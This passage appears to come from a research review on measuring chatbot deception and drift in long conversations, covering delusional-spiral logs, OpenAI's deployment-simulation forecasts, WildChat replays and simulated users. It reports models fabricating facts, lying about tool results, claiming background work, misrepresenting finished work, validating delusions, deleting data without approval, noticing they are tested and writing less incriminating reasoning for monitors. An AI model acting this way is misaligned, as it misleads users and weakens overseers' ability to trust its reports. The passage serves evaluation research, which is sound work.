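Outside researchers have had to rely on logs that users donate. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Where the model was recorded, it was usually GPT-4o.

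The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a declaration of romantic interest. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

Gemini coded 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, and 21.2% as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. But it applied the codes too freely. In 280 randomly chosen checks, Gemini found 49 matches, while the majority of three human readers found 25. For the code closest to deception, in which a chatbot misrepresents its own abilities, Gemini's agreement with the human majority was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08). The logs therefore provide no usable rate for the behaviour that Brooks encountered.

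Moore and colleagues found that the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. They controlled for each message's position, but only as a fraction of the conversation's length. A message halfway through a 20-message chat has 10 messages left, while one halfway through a 2,000-message chat has 1,000. The result therefore mostly shows that such messages are more common in long conversations, not that they become more common as a conversation continues. The researchers say that these topics might keep people talking, or that people who talk a lot might be more likely to reach them.

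Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to study how delusions persist from one message to the next. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, every such message raises the odds that later messages will endorse one too, and this influence then fades at a constant rate. For the chatbot's replies, the model amounts to:

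log odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + influence of the user's messages + influence of the chatbot's own messages

A similar equation predicts the user's messages. The table shows the estimated strength of each influence, how many of the affected speaker's turns it takes to fade by half, and its average size across all conversations.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average size (log odds) |
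|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect was almost gone a few replies later. The chatbot's own messages mattered more over time. A delusional reply had an average influence of 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another. Only about 6% of that influence remains ten replies later, but if every reply endorses the delusion, the effects add up to about four times that of a single reply.

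This fits the experiments in which a model's earlier errors led to new ones, and a remark by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) reports her saying that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that what they are saying has become absurd, and correcting course.

Mehta and colleagues stress that they measured dependence over time, which does not prove cause. If a conversation stays on faster-than-light travel for an hour, many replies in a row may endorse the same delusion because of the subject, even if no reply influences the next. The labelling may also have added to the measured dependence, since the judge model saw the three preceding messages each time and these could have affected its label. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral text, as Li and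 colleagues did for ordinary tasks, would test more directly whether they influence later ones.

The study also measured false content without checking what the chatbots knew, so it can't show how much of that content was deceptive.

### Rates in ordinary use

The 19 logs can't show how common such conversations are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem, "disempowerment", in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Disempowerment includes leading users to false beliefs, making moral judgements for them and taking over their personal decisions. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm.

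About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

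These are not deception rates. The most common distortion of reality was sycophantic validation, outright fabrication was rare, and the researchers did not test whether Claude had the correct information.

The main results don't break the rates down by conversation length, but they include some evidence of escalation. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality, most got worse as they went on. Where users asked Claude for moral verdicts or personal decisions, the pattern was more often stable. This evidence is indirect, because a model judged the trend from summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than from ratings of each turn. Selection also favours escalation, because a chat that starts normally enters the sample if it ends with a conspiracy theory but not if it stays normal.

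OpenAI has looked for problems in real use by having reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

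One example closely resembles the end of the Brooks case. ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, though it could not work that way. The user waited for hours and grew frustrated before ChatGPT admitted it couldn't do the work. The judge model inferred that the earlier promises were false because they contradicted this admission. The conversation involved no delusion, which suggests that chatbots also make false claims about their own abilities in everyday use.

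"Twice as likely" is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how often violations occur, and many violations have nothing to do with honesty. Conversation length may also explain part of the difference, since a longer conversation offers more opportunities both for a violation and for the user to become annoyed.

The method's main weakness for studying deception is that people often like being misled. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Brooks would probably have seemed enthusiastic for much of his three weeks. The car buyer would be delighted to hear that winter won't matter and might show no change of mood until the first frost.

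### Why long conversations can look worse than they are

The most detailed logs come from people who were harmed and who often knew of one another. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a man recognised his own experience in a newspaper article about Brooks and joined a support group Brooks had helped found. Brooks also helped Moore and colleagues find participants. People who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours without trouble had no reason to donate their logs, so nobody can tell from these studies what distinguishes a harmful long conversation from a harmless one.

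Company figures cover all users but may not measure how often chatbots deceive them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. That estimate describes the users' condition, and some of them would have been ill without a chatbot. Brooks's case also has no comparison to show what would have happened if he had discussed his idea with a sceptical friend in May 2025 instead.

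Even in a complete set of logs, longer conversations could appear to cause more deception when they don't, because people choose when to stop. Suppose 90 users have chats in which 5% of replies are misleading, and they leave after 10 turns. Another 10 users have chats in which 30% of replies are misleading, and they stay for 50 turns, perhaps because they enjoy the flattery. The overall rate would rise from 7.5% in the first 10 turns to 30% after that, even though the rate within each conversation stayed the same.

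Comparing early and late turns of the same conversations would avoid this error, but the topic or the model may have changed in between. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company said it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Someone who used GPT-4o before, during and after that update was using different versions of the model under the same name. Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied cover more than two years, so they may also include different versions of a model.

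The length of a chat can also understate its history. One participant asked ChatGPT for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into a series of conversations, each of which looks new in the logs. ChatGPT's exported logs also contain hidden messages, typically instructions or tool outputs, that can influence the replies. Moore and colleagues left these messages out of their analysis.

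## Replaying real conversations to estimate misbehaviour rates

Before release, a developer has no real conversations with a new model from which to estimate how often it will mislead people, but does have plenty with the previous model. In deployment simulation, the new model writes the next reply in some of those conversations. OpenAI published its version of this approach in June 2026, along with a test of the method's forecasts against what happened after release.

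### The procedure

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection.
2. It keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
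4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A judge model then labels each reply, using a fixed prompt for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The notation r(X → Y) means the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that users had with model Y, and r(X) means X's rate in real use. For example, the forecast of r(GPT-5.4) was r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2).

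If the car buyer's conversation were in the sample, the software might pick her first message, her ninth or her fortieth. At the fortieth, the new model would read thirty-nine cheerful replies from another model, so the history would be off-policy. The histories contain whatever users happened to type, which is presumably benign in most cases, though some users will have been trying to cause misbehaviour.

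The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for people who use ChatGPT mainly to work on documents.

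### How often the models deceived

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or unhealthy relationships with users, and seven of the other nine involve misleading the user. The table shows how often the judge found these seven, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | What the judge looks for | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
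| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true that its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
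| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claimed experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claimed background work | Says it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4's rates add up to about 1.1% of replies, and the true total is lower if the judge put some replies in more than one category. In *LH-Deception*, where a supervisor and repeated crises put pressure on the models, even the model that deceived least did so in 21% of replies. The two studies used different models and judges, but a gap this large suggests that rates from pressured simulations are poor estimates of how often people encounter deception in ordinary use.

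The list also misses some deception. When the car buyer's chatbot tells her she will hardly notice a difference in winter, it uses no tool and leaves no task unfinished. The judge would probably flag the reply only if the model's reasoning showed that it knew better or was unsure. The judge would also miss much of the sycophancy described earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to the kind of drift in her conversation.

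### How accurate the forecasts were

In the best-known result, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which are built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts tests.

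None of these cases involved deception, because the older tests cover only disallowed content. Three of the older tests' six misses were ties in which the tests found no extremist content from any model, so they could not predict whether it would rise or fall. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the older tests in 7 out of 10. When the researchers included all the behaviours they tracked, including deception, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the large changes.

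Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three releases. The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts almost 90 times as often as it gave unsafe replies about self-harm, so any forecast that put the common behaviours above the rare ones would correlate fairly well with the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

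A harder test is whether the simulation does better than assuming that nothing will change. The researchers registered this comparison in advance for GPT-5.4, and the simulation failed it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number the judge flagged. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66). It did better when rates changed a lot, with better scores on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and on only 3 of the other 9.

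The previous rate was the better forecast for five of the seven kinds of deception in the table. The simulation was better for the other two, background work and lying about tools. Its most impressive forecast was for lying about tools, where it predicted that the rate would triple and the real rate was within 5% of the prediction.

The overall result depends heavily on the fabricated facts category, since the simulation would have had the better average score without it. That category may also be one of the least reliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), removing personal details from conversations before replaying them may cause false positives for fabricated facts. The researchers also first recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation until they corrected it.

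The largest forecasting error was on calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. The forecast implied that GPT-5.4 had almost stopped doing this, but it did it three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more useful for discovering the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of a simulated release of that model found it. This is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

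The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved their software after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They used the second set for their main results. Neither set predicted the real rates better than the previous model's rates did.

Later forecasts have been harder to check. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent its work about 30% less often. The company compared simulations of the two models, so that any bias common to both would largely cancel out. But it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real rates, because it had changed the software too much in the meantime. The method's main advantage is that its forecasts can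 be proved wrong, which requires keeping the measurement the same until the results are in.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because the old model's conversations differ from those people will have with the new one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The ratio of forecast to reality is then a product of two parts:

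r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first bracket is the environment error. Both rates in it use the same model and conversations, so apart from chance, they can differ only because the replay is unrealistic. The second bracket is the prefix error, which comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's.

Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 20 per 100,000. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 15. The environment error is 10/20 = 0.5 and the prefix error is 15/10 = 1.5, so the forecast is 0.75 times the real rate. The two errors partly cancel, which makes the replay look more accurate than it is.

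The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with 21-fold in practice. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search repeated a month later may return different pages.

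The 2.5-fold figure is also some of the best evidence on whether off-policy histories distort a measured rate. Several experiments described earlier tested models on replies they had not written. Here the same model continued both its own conversations and another model's, and for most behaviours the difference was modest. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a history from a very different model might change the rate more. The average also includes opening messages, which come before any replies, so the error could be larger at turn 40 than it is overall.

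The prefix error includes changes in what people ask about as well as changes in the model's earlier replies. The typical week-to-week variation in a single model's misbehaviour rate was larger than the typical difference between successive releases. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

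### What the replays can show about drift

Deployment simulation measures how a model behaves after real conversation histories, but it does not measure the drift effect because the model was not also given the same messages in an empty chat for comparison. Many messages could not be tested that way, since a question like "what about the blue one?" makes no sense without the earlier conversation.

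The researchers report that, in preliminary experiments, having the new model continue a conversation for several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This seems to bear on drift, but there are several reasons not to take it as evidence that models behave much the same however long a conversation lasts.

The replayed conversations already contain a history. If the software picks the car buyer's fortieth message, the earlier turns can affect the new model's reply, even though it writes only one. Simulating three more turns would test whether turns 41 to 43 have any effect beyond that of the first forty, which is a much smaller question than whether turn 40 differs from turn 1.

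The forecasts are also averages over conversations of every length. Suppose that 95% of the sampled messches come early in a conversation, where 0.2% of replies are deceptive, and 5% come after turn 40, where 1% are. The average is then 0.24%, only 1.2 times the early rate, even though deception is five times as common in the late replies. That increase is smaller than the method's typical error, so a simulation that didn't reproduce drift could still give a good forecast.

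Williams and colleagues report no rates by conversation length in the main text or appendices. They also don't say how many turns they simulated or which behaviours they measured in the preliminary experiments. OpenAI lists simulating more than one reply as a possible way to make the method more realistic. In a separate post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI says an evaluation is most useful if it reflects how long real interactions last.

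A single reply also can't show how the user and the new model would influence each other. If the new model is more candid than the old one, it might mention winter range at turn 3, and the buyer might choose a different car. The replay would still give it her fortieth message about the original car, after thirty-nine turns without a correction, so it would test the new model on a history that the model would rarely produce. Conversely, a more flattering model's real conversations might go further wrong than any in the sample.

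The sampling method also affects how much weight long conversations get. If a dataset had nine conversations of two turns and one of forty, picking user messages at random, as in the June study, would select the long conversation 69% of the time, compared with 10% if conversations were picked at random. The GPT-5.6 forecasts sampled conversations and replaced the final reply in each, so they may give long conversations much less weight than the June study did.

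### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Replaying real conversations should make a test harder to recognise, and it did for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT use, simulated use and a set of traditional tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The table shows the percentage of transcripts each method flagged, with a range across groups for the traditional tests.

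| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test by a separate copy | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first measure shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about tests when it wrote the reply. The copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

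The traditional tests included coding problems, maths competitions and scenarios designed to provoke scheming, but no long, friendly conversations with a simulated user, so it is unclear whether a model would recognise that a car buyer was simulated. If the model recognised this and behaved better as a result, the simulated conversation would underestimate drift. Replaying a real conversation would probably avoid this problem.

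Newer models may notice replays more often, at least in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replayed 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents, with another model supplying the tool results. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The last comparison is not exact because several models had done the original work. But when a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, a little below the 50% expected from guessing.

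In these replays, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of these serious flags were not for deception, but Astra also received fewer of the milder flags associated with deception and concealed uncertainty. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so Astra's stated awareness of being tested does not explain the difference.

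A less reassuring explanation for some of the fall in flags is that the monitor could be missing more misbehaviour. It depends on the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information there. The ChatGPT forecasts have the same weakness, most obviously for fabricated facts, which the judge counts only if the model's reasoning reveals the fabrication.

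### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of roughly 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the misbehaviour rates in these replies with the models' rates in real use.

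The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. In the main study's comparison, forecasts from them were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.1 Thinking also hacked the calculator about as often in replayed WildChat conversations as it did in real use, although no model had behaved that way when people wrote the original messages. Individual forecasts were much less certain, and Sheahan and Carroll had to allow for errors of up to about 11-fold in either direction to include 95% of them.

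WildChat's estimates are least accurate for deception. Sheahan and Carroll identify six behaviours as most relevant to agents that use tools and carry out tasks: misrepresented work, promises of background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. The list includes all but one of the kinds of deception in the table above. The errors for these six behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the others. This ratio is hard to reconcile with the much smaller average errors, and most of it could come from a few categories in which WildChat produced almost no cases. Even so, WildChat's estimates are clearly less accurate for deception than for disallowed content.

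Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. That makes sense, because a confident answer alone gives the judge little evidence that the model was uncertain.

WildChat's main limitation for studying drift is that its conversations are short. About 67% of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A forecast based on them mostly predicts how a model behaves at the very start of a conversation.

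Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 checked replies to 10,000 prompts for anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn conversations meant to elicit serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973, and they agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

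The two tests may agree because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs how models behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as overconfidence and poor judgement about when to refuse. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Newer models may also do better on both tests, which would produce much of the agreement even if the tests measured different things. An OpenAI model was the judge and might have favoured its own company's models, though replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the models' ranking.

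This agreement does not show that short conversations can stand in for long ones. If every model deceived people twice as often at turn 40 as at turn 1, the ranking would be the same at both turns.

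## Choosing which conversation histories to test

To estimate how often a model deceives people in real use, an evaluator should test representative histories, meaning ones that resemble the conversations people actually have, in the same proportions. Estimating how much a long conversation changes that rate calls for matched histories, which lead up to the same question and differ only in the feature under study.

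The rate in use is a weighted average:

rate in use = Σ P(q, h) × P(deceptive reply | q, h)

Here P(q, h) is the share of real use in which question q follows history h. The drift effect compares two deception rates for the same question. Neither the rate in use nor the drift effect is a good predictor of the other. A model that deceives in 1% of replies at every length has a rate in use of 1% and no drift. A model that never deceives before turn 40 but deceives in 20% of later replies has a large drift effect, yet if only 1% of replies come that late, its rate in use is 0.2%.

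### Conversations, turns or users

Even a representative sample depends on what the evaluator picks at random. Suppose one person has two chats, one of 2 turns and one of 10, and a second person has a single chat of 100 turns. The table shows how likely each chat is to supply the tested reply.

| What the evaluator picks | 2-turn chat | 10-turn chat | 100-turn chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turn | 2% | 9% | 89% |
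| A conversation, then a turn in it | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A user, then a conversation, then a turn | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Now suppose that the shortest conversation has no deceptive replies, the middle one has 1 and the longest has 20. The deception rate is 18.8% if the evaluator picks turns, 10% if she picks conversations and 12.5% if she picks users. She could also report that two of the three conversations, and both users, had at least one deceptive reply. These figures are all correct but measure different things, so readers need to know the unit to interpret a published rate.

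A measured rate can depend on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but only 0.03% of messages do. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These estimates concern users' states, not deception, but a deception rate could differ just as much between the two units.

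### Finding deception in rare long chats

Most chats are short, so a representative sample contains few long ones. Suppose an evaluator tests one reply from each of 10,000 chats. The table compares a uniform sample, in which every chat is equally likely to be picked, with a sample split equally between three lengths.

| Length | Share of chats | Deception rate | Expected deceptive replies, uniform sample | Expected deceptive replies, equal split |
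|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 9% | 0.2% | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Long | 1% | 1% | 1 | 33 |

The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.118%. The uniform sample should estimate this rate fairly well, but it has only 100 long chats. There is a 37% chance that none of the replies tested in those chats is deceptive, and the evaluator would then see no sign that deception is ten times as common in long chats as in short ones.

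The equal split is stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the chats into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. It yields about 33 deceptive replies from long chats, enough for a useful estimate. To get the overall rate, she has to weight each group's rate by its real share of chats. If she pooled the replies instead, she would report 0.43%, more than three times the true rate.

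The equal split gives a more precise comparison of lengths than a uniform sample, but a less precise estimate of the overall rate. The standard error for long chats falls from 1.0 to 0.17 percentage points, while that of the overall rate rises from 0.034 to 0.050 points because the sample has fewer of the short chats that make up most use.

The weights also have to match the unit of the overall rate, such as chats or turns. If the three kinds of chat last 2, 10 and 100 turns, long chats make up 1% of chats but 27% of turns. With the same three deception rates, the overall rate per turn is 0.37%.

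Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for very rare failures in deployment simulation. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, so a developer could oversample conversations in which failure is more likely and then correct for the bias. This works only if the developer can guess which conversations those are, and length would be an easy criterion to start with.

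### What it means to find nothing

If an evaluator finds no deceptive replies among n independent replies, the true rate of deception is probably below 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would leave only about a 5% chance of finding none. This is called the rule of three. With 100,000 replies, the limit is 0.003%, which is also the figure Sheahan and Carroll give for their sample of public conversations.

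The limit applies only to the mixture of chats in the sample. In the population above, 100,000 randomly chosen chats would include about 1,000 long ones. If no replies in those long chats were deceptive, the limit for long chats would be 0.3%, a hundred times the overall limit.

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator will notice a problem after a single deceptive reply. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, this gave a limit of 0.00286%, almost the same as the rule of three gives for 100,000 replies.

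### Several replies from one chat

Testing many turns of the same chat is cheap, but the replies are not independent. If the car buyer's chatbot plays down winter range at turn 30, it may well do so again at turn 31. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of replies tested per chat, and r is the correlation between replies from the same chat. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives roughly how many independent replies would give the same information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests built from related prompts. With r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25.

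With 40 turns per chat and the same correlation, the design effect is 4.9. An evaluator who tests 10,000 replies from 250 such chats learns about as much as she would from 2,040 replies in separate chats. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect. Hers would be about 2.2 times as wide as a calculation that treats every reply as independent would suggest.

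The correlation for deception may be higher than 0.1. In the logs of delusional conversations, one delusional reply roughly tripled the odds of another. Instead of guessing the correlation, an evaluator can use clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for groups of related questions. If the same people contribute several chats, the evaluator should cluster by person, because one person's chats may also resemble each other.

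### Where histories can come from

Each source of histories has a different weakness:

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own logs | Real users and current topics | Outsiders rarely have access, and an older model wrote the replies |
| Public datasets | Anyone can repeat the test | Mostly short and often old |
| Simulated users | Any length, with the tested model writing its own replies | The users may not behave like people |
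| Scripts | Every model gets the same messages | The user can't react to what the model says |
| Summaries and memory profiles | They match what some products give the model | Results depend on how the product writes them |

Public datasets contain some longer conversations, but evaluators have to search for them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 conversations in which people spent at least four turns on a single task, drawn from WildChat and a similar collection. These averaged about seven turns, far fewer than the forty in the car buyer's conversation.

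Some tests combine a script with a simulated user. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user has a fixed objective at certain turns but words each message to fit the tested model's last reply. This keeps conversations comparable while letting the user respond to the model. For a test of benign drift, the script could fix the topics, such as a loan at turn 10 and paint colours at turn 20, and leave the rest to the simulated user.

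If a product condenses long chats or adds a memory profile, a realistic test should do the same, because earlier experiments found that profiles can increase sycophancy more than full transcripts do. Measuring user satisfaction can't replace this test. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them, but this doesn't show whether the replies were equally honest.

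### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users are the easiest way to produce long on-policy conversations, but recent comparisons have found large differences between them and real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer service tasks that researchers normally give to a simulated customer. They scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at once, and the customer service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. But the people were paid to play customers, so even they may have been more patient than customers with a real problem.

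Liu and colleagues gave user simulators the same tasks that real users had brought to a chatbot. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a detailed character, wrote about 2,100 in the same number of turns. Simulated users also tended to give more positive feedback and reveal more about themselves. Both tendencies could affect a study of drift, since praise may encourage flattery and personal details give a model more to flatter.

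*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) makes the comparison most relevant to deception, using a newer release of WildChat that runs to July 2025. Huang found 1,777 conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, then compared the user's next message with one written by a simulator, GPT-6 Luna. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

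Luna seemed to respond mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judge model considered wrong, Luna disputed it 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

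Simulated buyers could hide drift. If the chatbot says that winter will hardly matter, a real buyer who loves the car will probably be pleased, but a simulated buyer like Luna might point out that cold weather drains batteries. That would put the correct answer back into the history and make later deception less likely.

Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, responded to challenges and endorsements in a more human way but pushed back too often, after up to half of the challenges. Showing Luna examples of real users' messages did not make it more sensitive to the assistant's position. Telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew helped somewhat, reducing how often it disputed wrongly endorsed beliefs from 56.6% to 41.3%. Huang did not control what the assistant said, and a model from the same family as Luna judged which beliefs were correct, so the exact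 figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

Zhou and colleagues' simulators were too agreeable, while most of Huang's were too argumentative. The tasks and models differed, so both results may be right, and an evaluator can't apply a standard correction. Using several simulators helps detect the quirks of any one of them, but *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that simulators may agree because they share an error. It also notes that part of a shared error may cancel out when groups are compared. This would favour measuring drift as a difference between conditions, as long as the simulated user's behaviour is off by the same amount in each.

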